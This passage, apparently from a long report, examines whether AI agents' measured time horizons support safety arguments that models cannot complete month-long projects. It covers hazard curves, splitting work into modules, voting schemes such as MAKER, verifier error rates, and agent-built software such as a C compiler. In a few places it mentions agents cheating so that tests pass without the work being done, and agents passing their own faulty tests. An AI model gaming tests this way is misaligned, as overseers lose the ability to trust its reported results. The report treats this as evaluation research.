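The falling hazard curve comes from comparing results on short tasks with results on different, longer ones. The fits don't follow any agent through a task, so they don't show that an agent struggles at first and then becomes steadily less likely to fail. Hamilton reads the curve partly that way, and finds it reassuring that models seem to overcome problems as they go.

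A mixture of tasks can produce the same curve even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. In an invented example, half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. The hazard is constant within each group, with a half-life of 60 hours for easy tasks and 4 hours for hard ones. At 12 hours the agent completes 87% of the easy tasks and about 12% of the hard ones, so its overall 50% horizon is almost exactly 12 hours. At 3 hours it completes 78% of all tasks, very close to the Weibull and logistic figures.

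In the pooled results, the hazard starts high and then declines, because the hard attempts fail early and leave mostly easy ones. By 160 hours the average success rate is about 8%, close to the logistic prediction. No project in the pool has that chance of success, since the easy ones have about 16% and the hard ones about one in a trillion.

Ord pointed out this effect in his 2025 essay, before Hamilton's fits existed, and noted that a constant hazard could hold within every task even if the average did not show it. METR's tasks are probably mixed in this way, since GPT-5 consistently passes some tasks near its horizon and consistently fails others, which would be very unlikely if they all carried similar risks. Some of the decline in hazard may still come from agents catching their own errors, which they sometimes do, and pass-or-fail data are not enough to separate the two causes. Separating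 them would require recording where in each attempt the agent first made an error it could not recover from.

The same doubt applies to the gap between agents and humans. METR's results give each model its own curve, but the human curve combines many people. Some of the difference between the human k of 0.37 and the models' k of 0.6 or more may therefore come from pooling strong and weak participants, rather than from humans being better at recovering from mistakes.

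If mixing explains much of the decline, a curve fitted to a whole suite is weak evidence about any one project. To argue that an agent cannot build a certain compiler, a developer needs to know whether compilers are among the easy projects or the hard ones, and the horizon alone doesn't show that. Knowing the kind of project could justify a far lower estimate than the average, or a higher one. If an agent never failed at some kind of work, whatever the length, its average success rate would level off at the share of projects of that kind, and the premise that success keeps falling would be false for those projects.

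### Very reliable performance

The curves also give different estimates of the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, the constant hazard gives the longest estimate, about 10 minutes. The logistic curve with a slope of 1 gives 7 minutes, and the Weibull curve with a k of 0.7 gives less than 2. With that k, the hazard starts high and then falls, so the Weibull curve predicts more failures on brief tasks than the constant hazard does, but better odds on a month-long project.

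The gap is larger with the values Hamilton fitted. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as that of METR's curve, and the gap keeps growing at higher success rates. He slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR's March note gives some evidence that its logistic curve is too optimistic at high success rates, since the curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks and models do occasionally fail them.

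Even the 80% horizon is disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. But METR's own alternative curves for recent models mostly lengthened the 80% horizon, in some cases doubling it. Several of those curves followed the observed success rates without assuming a particular formula, so they are hard to reconcile with a tenfold overestimate.

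More data could in principle settle the 99% horizon. Kwa called for roughly 300 diverse tasks in each band of length, which is more than METR's entire suite contained at the time. So many are needed because an agent that fails 1% of tasks would complete 100 of them without a failure more than a third of the time, and even 300 tasks would include only about three failures. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set might leave out the kind of task that the agent fails in real use. For failure rates near one in 10,000, Hamilton thinks that distinguishing his curve from METR's would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

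METR adds that tasks for measuring a 99% horizon would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. It expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as 50% and 80% horizons. That may well be right, but a growth rate doesn't show how long the 99% horizon is now, which anyone would need to know before dividing a month of work into hundreds of short modules.

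## Splitting a project into short tasks

Someone with a month-long project and an agent with a 12-hour time horizon can give the agent the project in pieces. The fourth premise of the inability argument requires the agent to attempt the project as one unbroken task, which it never does in this case. But the argument fails only if the pieces add up to a working whole, and splitting the project doesn't by itself make that more likely.

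### What a divided project needs

To split a compiler into short tasks, someone has to write a plan that lists the modules and the order in which agents will build them. Each module also needs an interface, an exact description of what it receives from other modules and what it must return. If the parser records the place of an error as a line number and the checking stage expects a character position, the compiler can fail even though each module works on its own. The project also needs a record of decisions, because an agent that starts on module 30 with an empty context doesn't know why module 3 stores whole numbers in 64 bits. One person building the compiler alone would remember much of this without writing it down, so dividing the project adds work that the project length doesn't include.

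A person, a program or another agent can supply all this. If an agent writes the plan, planning becomes another task it can fail, and one wrong interface may break every module that uses it.

### Forty modules and no checks

Suppose the plan, the interfaces and the record are perfect, and the 160-hour project is split into 40 four-hour modules. A new agent builds each module, nobody checks anything until the end, and the project succeeds only if all 40 modules are right. Its chance of success is then the success rate on one module raised to the power of 40. The table uses the same 12-hour horizon and three curves as before.

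| Curve | One agent, 160 hours | One 4-hour module | All 40 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.01% | 79.4% | 0.01% |
| Weibull (k = 0.7) | 1.4% | 72.5% | 0.0003% |
| Logistic (b = 1) | 7% | 75% | 0.001% |

Under a constant hazard, dividing the project doesn't change its chance of success, because a new agent is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as the one it replaces. Under the other two curves, dividing the project makes success far less likely, because the risk of failure is highest at the start and every new agent has to start again. Smaller modules lower the chance of success further, to about one in 300 million under the Weibull curve with 160 one-hour modules.

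An agent must succeed on each of 40 unchecked modules 98.3% of the time to have an even chance of finishing the project. An agent with a 12-hour horizon is that reliable only on tasks of up to about 18 minutes under a constant hazard, or about four minutes under the Weibull curve.

One argument based on this arithmetic is that dividing a long plan among agents is strictly worse than letting one agent keep trying. With a 40-hour horizon and the same Weibull curve, a single agent has a 16% chance of completing a 160-hour plan. If ten agents each take 16 hours of the plan, each has a 69% chance of finishing its part, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 2.6%. If the single agent attempts the whole plan ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 83%.

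The ten attempts are useful, however, only if someone can tell which one worked, so the argument includes a check on the single agent's finished project. It holds only if nobody checks the divided agents' work between modules. If someone could recognise a faulty 16-hour module just as reliably and order another attempt, the divided plan would take about 230 hours of work on average, compared with about 1,000 for the single agent.

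The disadvantage of new agents may also be smaller than calculated, because the calculation applies the average success rate on four-hour tasks to every module, as though each module came at random from the whole suite. In the earlier example of a pool that is half easy and half hard, agents complete about 73% of four-hour tasks, and 40 such modules in a row again have about a 0.0003% chance. But a project made entirely of easy modules has a 16% chance however many agents share it, because the hazard within it is constant. If ten of its 40 modules are hard, the chance drops to about 0.02%.

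Some evidence also suggests that agents make fewer errors on a short piece of work when they start it afresh. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave language models the solution method for two puzzles and compared a single response containing every move with a separate call for each move, in which the model saw only the current position. Separate calls generally did better, although GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it could make any number of moves before restarting. Splitting can therefore lower the hazard itself, which the multiplication doesn't account for. But for 40 unchecked modules to have an even chance of all succeeding under a constant hazard, splitting would have to cut the failure rate on each one from 21% to under 2%.

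### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make each piece of a very long task reliable enough for the whole task to succeed. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. Leading models working alone had managed five or six disks, at most 63 moves, before their success rate fell to zero.

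MAKER starts a new agent for every move. The agent receives the rules, the method for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It must return its move and the resulting position. A program passes both to the next agent, which receives no other information about earlier moves.

Before counting an answer, the program discards it if it is too long or has the wrong format, for example if the new position lists a disk twice. It does not try to repair the answer. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that badly formatted answers often followed confused reasoning, so the move was more likely to be wrong.

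The program then collects answers for the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if the move and the new position both match exactly.

A short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and that all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and any particular sequence of those votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1−p)^(w+k). The right answer's sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Since one of the two answers eventually wins, the right one does so with probability

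p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, a lead of two votes gives practically no chance of a perfect solution, a lead of three gives about 34%, and a lead of four gives about 99%. An agent that is wrong on one step in ten would have about a 98% chance with a lead of eight. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at p = 0.99 a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger. The total cost grows in proportion to s ln s, slightly faster than the number of steps.

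For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, without tools. They set k to 3 and discarded answers longer than 750 tokens. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 for the first answer to each move and 0.1 for the others. In short answers, the model made an error roughly once in 1,000 moves, so a lead of three was enough. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

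The run needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million answers, and the first three rounds made up nearly all of the cost. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of moves and then projected the cost of a full solution. Of the proprietary models they considered, gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost, saving thousands of dollars. Some more expensive models made fewer errors, but using one would have required paying its higher price at least a million times.

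### Why the puzzle was easy to divide

Every prompt contained the method for solving the puzzle: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution (following it), and they set out to test only execution.

The position of 20 disks also fits on one line, and the next agent needs only that line and the previous move. A half-built compiler has no such summary. An agent writing the stage that generates instructions may need to know about a choice in the parser that nobody thought to record.

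A million-step puzzle is also not a long project in the sense that matters for time horizons. Moving the disks by hand would take a person more than 1,400 hours at five seconds a move, but a programmer would write a short program that prints the solution. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that their aim was to study reliability over many steps. That is reasonable, and the result is good evidence that length alone need not make a chain of model calls fail, but it is much weaker evidence that agents can replace months of skilled work.

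The voting also depends on the steps being tiny. If each agent made m moves before the vote, two agents would agree only if all m moves matched, and the expected cost would rise exponentially with m. Suppose each move is right 99% of the time and the target is a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, 100 moves per agent would then cost about twice as much as one move per agent, and 1,000 would cost more than 10,000 times as much as one. A four-hour software module involves so many choices that two good programmers would almost never write it identically.

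*Self-consistency*, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one, can split the votes for correct answers even with short programs, because many different programs can be correct. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that taking five samples raised scores by only 2 percentage points on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and by half a point on a benchmark of function calls. A system could group programs by behaviour instead of text, but it would then need a way to judge behaviour, such as a set of tests.

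Meyerson and colleagues also had agents divide problems themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each simpler problem. With enough votes, this system, again using gpt-4.1-mini, multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. But multiplication has a well-known division into parts, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents could find good interfaces for a compiler. Meyerson and colleagues say they don't yet know which tasks are hard to divide this way.

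They see a safety benefit in the approach, since small models with narrow jobs are easier to confine and audit. But the approach also makes inability arguments harder to defend. A developer could correctly report that a small model working alone fails at the 20-disk puzzle, while someone else uses the same model to solve it one move at a time.

### Errors that more votes don't remove

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right one about 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten picks it less than 2% of the time. With a three-vote lead, one such step would limit the chance of a perfect solution to about 23%, even if the model made no errors on the other steps.

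MAKER came closest to this on move 10,241, which took 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers in which the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and chose the same illegal move. The two answers described different resulting positions, so their votes were counted separately. The correct answer eventually pulled ahead, and it kept gaining when the researchers drew more samples afterwards.

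Discarding malformed answers helped mainly with errors that recurred when the model answered the same question again. When the program tried to repair malformed answers and allowed very long ones, the first two answers were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if the errors were independent. Stricter rules that discarded these answers removed many of the cases. For the errors that remain, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models.

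The method failed on a harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping, because of repeated errors. The player swaps two blocks of n pieces along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé found that OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 upward it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Using one agent per move, with voting, failed from n = 12, where the puzzle takes only 168 moves, because some of those moves were hard and a wrong one could not be undone.

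Their alternative, also named LEAD, gives agents a little more context. The system accepts the next move if several agents agree on it. Otherwise, it generates eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, then takes a vote on the disputed move. Looking ahead can reveal that a bad move leads to a contradiction. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles up to n = 13. The best module size may therefore be larger than the smallest possible one, since an agent that sees too little of the project can't correct an earlier mistake.

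Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models mostly had trouble with different moves. This suggests that a group of models could get past steps where one model keeps failing. A developer who tests only its own model would miss this. An inability argument that relies on one model's repeated errors is also weak if users can send the modules it finds difficult to a competitor's model.

### Networks of agents that check one another

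Modules in a building project usually depend on one another in several directions rather than in a single chain, and one test may cover many of them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses such structures with the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message when some of its bits are missing.

In their model, a task consists of many yes-or-no claims, such as "this function is correct". One agent judges each claim, and checkers test small groups of claims together. An agent may fail to give a verdict, a checker may time out, and a message between them may get lost, but every verdict given is correct.

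In one example, a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has an arithmetic slip in step 3. The agents judging steps 1 and 2 approve them, while the agents judging steps 3 and 4 reach no verdict. One checker then passes steps 1 and 4 as a pair, and since a passed check clears every step it covers, step 4 is settled. Another checker fails steps 1, 2 and 3 as a group. Steps 1 and 2 are known to be sound, so the fault must be in step 3. If the agent judging step 2 had also reached no verdict, the failed check would not have shown whether step 2 or step 3 was wrong, because a failed check locates a fault only when every other step it covers is known to be sound.

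For large networks in which each check covers only a few claims, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove a formula for the share of claims that remain unsettled after a given number of rounds. They also prove that the network meets a chosen target when its reliability is above a certain threshold. The three kinds of failure can't be combined into a single error rate, so a designer has to work out separately the benefits of better checkers, additional agents and more dependable messages.

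In a network of limited size, a group of claims can stay unsettled however many rounds the agents run, because the checks that could settle one claim depend on other claims in the group. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that adding the right overlapping checks removes all such groups up to a chosen size. They also show that in large networks, no other method of combining verdicts leaves fewer claims unsettled than theirs, among methods that use only local information and never certify a false claim.

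These theorems give good reason to expect that a divided project can succeed despite many missing verdicts if its checks overlap. But they don't cover confident errors or failures shared by several agents, which caused the trouble in the puzzles. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik cite MAKER as an example of such a structure, but only its discarded answers fit the model, because a wrong vote is a false verdict, not a missing one. In software, the equivalent of a false verdict is a faulty module that passes its tests. The theory also assumes that no single part connects to a large share of the others, whereas nearly every module of a compiler may rely on the same code for representing programs.

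## Checkpoints, tests and retries

The 40-module project almost never succeeds when nobody tests anything until the end, because a single faulty module ruins it. If someone tests each module as soon as an agent finishes it, a failure costs a few hours of work instead of the whole project. The procedure is a loop:

1. An agent attempts the next module, starting from the last checkpoint.
2. A verifier, which may be a set of tests, a model or a person, accepts or rejects the result.
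3. If the verifier accepts the module, the scaffold saves the project as a new checkpoint.
4. If the verifier rejects it, the scaffold restores the last checkpoint and starts another attempt.

### What a checkpoint has to preserve

Programmers already have most of the necessary tools. Version control software such as Git keeps a copy of every saved state of the code, so one command can undo a failed module. Version control cannot undo anything outside the code, such as an email the agent has sent.

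Agents can record decisions, finished modules and failed approaches in a file of progress notes. Within one long attempt, the scaffold can summarise the conversation when it grows too long for the model to read, and the agent continues from the summary.

Summarising the conversation may lower an agent's performance, though the loss seems modest. METR tried a simple scaffold with automatic summaries on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and expected it to do worse than the usual scaffold in a direct comparison, although METR had spent much less time refining it. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents extended software features in stages. They passed the tests about 5 or 6 percentage points less often in stages where the scaffold had summarised the conversation than in stages of similar size where it had not.

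Wrong notes can delay a long project. *Coding Agents for Coding Theory* (2026) describes a five-week project in which agents improved on published results about error-correcting codes. The agents also recorded wrong conclusions about what they had already searched, which kept them from finding one of the improvements for three weeks. Nobody routinely checked the notes, although a program could check the finished codes.

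### What retries cost with a perfect verifier

Suppose the verifier never makes a mistake, and each attempt at a four-hour module has a 79.4% chance of success, as a constant hazard and a 12-hour horizon imply. Each module then takes an average of 1/0.794, or 1.26, attempts. The 40 modules take about 50 attempts, equivalent to 202 hours of human work instead of 160. Retrying adds about 26% more work and raises the project's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100%. Even with a limit of five attempts per module, all 40 modules pass 98.5% of the time.

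The choice of survival curve also matters much less. The extra work is 38% under the Weibull curve and 33% under the logistic, whereas the three curves' predictions for one unbroken attempt differed by a factor of 700. The loop depends only on success rates on four-hour tasks, for which METR has plenty of data, so it largely avoids extrapolating to month-long tasks.

This calculation assumes that an agent starting module 20 from a sound checkpoint does as well as one starting module 1. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested something close to this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They took 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects and asked agents to make the changes one at a time. Each request started a new conversation with the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests checked every step. In one experiment, agents retried earlier requests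 until all of them passed. Their success rate on the next request was then, on average, only one percentage point lower than when they started from the original developers' code.

Agents do much worse when they build on errors. Wang and colleagues never told agents their test results or restored earlier code. Agents passed the new tests at 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Some of this gap arises because hard features tend to be hard at every stage, but when agents were compared on the same stage, the pass rates were still 73% after a success and 29% after a failure. In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

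Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment also left errors in place, and its results roughly match the arithmetic for unchecked chains. Agents completed about 95% of requests attempted one at a time, which implies a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row (0.95 to the power of 20). In the chains, agents got every request right at its own step, without breaking earlier work, 39% of the time.

### When the verifier accepts faulty modules

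The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of faulty modules that the verifier accepts. If p is the chance that an attempt produces a sound module, and the verifier accepts every sound one, an attempt can end in three ways. The verifier accepts a sound module with probability p, accepts a faulty one with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise rejects the module, so the loop repeats. An accepted module is therefore sound with probability

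p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The whole project is sound with this probability raised to the power of 40, if errors in different modules are independent.

| False acceptance rate | One accepted module is sound | All 40 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 90% |
| 5% | 98.7% | 60% |
| 20% | 95.1% | 13% |
| 100% (no checking) | 79.4% | 0.01% |

A larger budget for retries doesn't improve these figures, because the loop stops as soon as the verifier accepts something. A longer horizon does help, but verification can limit a project more than the horizon does. With a false acceptance rate of 20%, raising the agent's horizon from 12 hours to 40 raises the project's chance of success from 13% to 57%. Keeping the 12-hour agent and cutting the false acceptance rate to 5% raises the chance to 60%.

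Smaller modules don't solve the problem either. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, dividing the project into 160 one-hour modules raises the chance of success only from 60% to 62% under a constant hazard. Under the Weibull curve, it lowers the chance from 47% to 36%, because agents produce more faulty modules in total, so the verifier has more opportunities to let one through.

A verifier can also reject sound modules. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a more general formula, in which the verifier accepts a share τ of sound work:

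τp / (τp + (1 − p)f)

If f is 5% and τ is 80%, the 40-module project succeeds 53% of the time instead of 60%, and the average number of attempts per module rises from 1.24 to 1.55. False rejections are therefore much less harmful than false acceptances as long as the agent can try again. If it can't, false rejections can make checking do more harm than good. In Iyengar's data on an agent that repairs software, using a model to filter single attempts cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

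Requiring all 40 modules to be sound is strict, since useful compilers have bugs. Tests of the whole compiler may also reveal a fault that a module's own tests missed. Someone can then return to an earlier checkpoint and redo some of the work built on the faulty module. The 13% in the table is the chance of a faultless project, and the chance of a usable one could be much higher.

### How good the available verifiers are

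Testing by the agent itself takes the fewest resources of any check, but it appears to be a poor one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply a false acceptance rate of about 70%. A check this weak would raise the 40-module project's chance of success from about one in 10,000 to about two in 10,000.

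Agents should still test their work. They use their tests to find and fix errors before they finish, so the success rate already includes much of the benefit. The remaining errors are often ones the agent's tests could not reveal, for instance because it misread the specification and then tested for the wrong behaviour. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case in engineering software, where an agent's program passed the agent's own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

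Asking a second model to review the work did not help much in Cuadron and Gupta's study. Ten models each judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. The other three were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The test was demanding because agents had already submitted every wrong implementation as finished, which is also the kind of work a reviewer would see during a project.

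More reviewers don't necessarily solve this, because they can make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The additional judgements did help on a set of science questions.

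Tests written by people are better, but they still accept some wrong code. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that has agents repair real open-source programs and checks the repairs with the projects' own tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which 7.8% of the repairs that passed were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to strengthen the tests by covering neglected code and writing plausible but wrong repairs that the tests should reject. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had previously passed, or about 20%.

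These percentages are the faulty share of accepted work, so they correspond to one minus the middle column of the table, not to false acceptance rates. Even at 7.8%, a 40-module project would have only a 4% chance of being faultless. The 20% may be somewhat too high, because strict tests can reject valid solutions. Before their main evaluation, the researchers who strengthened the tests found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of one reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests.

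Agents can also help improve tests when they have something reliable to compare a program with. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents received a problem statement and one reference solution. One agent, Codex, audited 20,375 programs and found 589 faulty ones that the official tests had accepted. Five agents together found 906. These results are more encouraging than those on self-testing and review, but many new projects have no reference solution.

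A verifier that is good enough for one model may not be for its successor. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a more thorough version. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, but 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o, whose remaining errors are probably subtler. These models are old and the problems are short, so the exact rates may not carry over. But if the false acceptance rate of the compiler's tests rose from 5% to 20% when a 40-hour agent replaced the 12-hour one, the project would be slightly less likely to succeed.

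### Modules that fail on every attempt

Retries also help less when the same modules fail each time. Suppose each module has a 2% chance of being one the agent can't complete, however often it tries. A 40-module project then has at most a 45% chance (0.98^40) of succeeding, even with a perfect verifier and an unlimited budget.

Researchers measure the benefit of repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that pass@k is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k if every attempt at a task has the same independent chance of success ρ. Applying this formula to an average success rate overestimates pass@k when some tasks are much harder than others. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts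 would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but the measured success rates for individual problems imply 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Newer agents show the same pattern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% in all 20 attempts. Retries therefore help a lot if someone can recognise the successful attempt. But the model never completed about one task in ten, and a project of 40 such tasks would have only about a 1% chance of including none that it always failed.

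Failures can also cluster in one kind of work. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 54% of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts, but none of the 18 tasks in another group.

Cuadron and Gupta found that eight attempts at a whole chain raised the average completion rate from 51% to 71%. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 16% of chains and all ten failed another 16%. If the models' failures were independent, fewer than one chain would fall into either group. Switching models may therefore help less than the differences between models on puzzles suggest.

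They also tested how much agents gain from being told that they have failed. After each failed request, agents received one message saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work. This raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%, though the repairs also broke working code in some chains. Repeating the message had diminishing returns. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 30% of its failures in the first round and 54% after eight. If each round had independently had a 30% chance of repairing each remaining failure, eight rounds would have repaired 94%.

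Telling the agents which tests had failed raised the repair rate to 46% in one round, about as much as three rounds of telling them only that their code had failed. Unlike in the loop with checkpoints, the agents kept working on their faulty code in the same conversation. A fresh attempt might escape a misunderstanding that the agent keeps repeating.

Re-planning removes the 45% limit when the trouble comes from how the project was divided. If one stage of the compiler keeps failing because its interface leaves out information it needs, a planner can change the interface, merge the stage with its neighbour, choose a simpler design, use a free component instead, or assign the module to another model. None of this helps if every workable design requires something no available agent can do. It also doesn't help if the verifier accepts the faulty stage, because then nobody knows the plan needs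 changing.

A person can also remove the limit by building the modules that the agent cannot. If 2% of modules are impossible for the agent, a 40-module project has an average of 0.8 of them, which is about three hours of skilled work.

A module may also seem impossible because its test is broken. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its benchmark's verifiers, of which 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work. The researchers had first blamed the model for 27 of the 28. Iyengar reports that all 175 systems tested failed the same 26 of the 500 tasks in a version of SWE-bench, but some of those tasks may have faulty tests as well. Before treating repeated failure as evidence that an agent can't do a task, a developer should confirm that a correct solution would pass.

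### METR's composite agent

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a calculation similar to choosing the best of many attempts. For each task in its suite, METR took the result of the agent that did best, then fitted a time horizon to these results as if they came from a single agent. This combined horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. It rose to 15 hours 35 minutes when METR left out tasks it thought might be faulty.

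METR calculated the composite figure from the best agent's results on each task to find out how long a horizon its suite could still measure. It warns that the figure is biased well upward as an estimate of what an agent could do. Because METR picks the best agent after seeing the results, the figure reflects luck as well as ability. If ten agents each have a 50% chance of completing a task and each attempts it eight times, the best success rate among them will average about 76%, even though they are equally able. The best results may also include attempts that cheated and that the scoring program wrongly accepted. METR doubts that anyone could build a composite agent that came close to this performance with only one attempt per task.

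That objection is weaker for someone who can pay for several attempts and check them, since a verifier also selects work after seeing the results. Cheating remains a problem, because every retry gives the agent another chance to pass a test without doing the work. The 10-hour figure is too high for any one of METR's agents working alone, but it may not be for a team that runs several agents on each module and has a better verifier than METR's scoring program.

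## Long software projects that agents have built

By the calculations above, an agent with a time horizon of hours should be able to help complete a project of many months if the project divides well and has good tests. In 2026 several developers tried this on real software and described the results.

### A C compiler

In February, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents to work on a compiler for the programming language C. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. According to *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the goal was to write, from scratch in the language Rust, a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini specified a few features of the design and left the rest to the agents.

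Each agent ran in an endless loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. The agent began each session in a clean environment, with a standard prompt to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and decide what to do next. It had no memory of earlier sessions, so it kept notes on its progress and on failed approaches.

No agent gave the others orders. To claim a job, such as handling "if" statements, an agent put a small text file with the job's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, Git made the second one choose a different job. After finishing, the agent merged its changes with the other agents' changes and deleted the file.

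Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found existing test suites for compilers, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block changes that broke working code. He didn't direct the agents' individual steps, but he kept improving the tests and checks while they worked.

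This arrangement worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established free C compiler. A new test program used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test program could switch some of those files to GCC and try again to narrow the search. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some pairs of files still failed together although each worked separately, and finding those pairs took another round of testing.

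Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in total, and wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines. That averages roughly 50 lines and $10 per session. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

It also has some serious gaps:

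- On x86 processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for this piece, but the limit is 32, so it calls GCC instead.
- The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run, were still unreliable. Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- Its programs run less efficiently than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
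- It fails to build some projects, so it cannot simply replace an existing compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. The 16-bit code generator is a good example of a module that an agent can't build however often it tries. This failure did not stop the project, because using GCC for that step was enough to get Linux running.

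### Cursor's browser, and how agents coordinate

A month earlier, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had tried a larger project with many more agents. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch. They wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files.

Cursor's first method was similar to the one that worked for the compiler. All agents had equal status, and they claimed tasks in a shared file that only one agent could change at a time. Agents held the lock on this file for too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Some crashed while holding the lock, and others changed the file without it.

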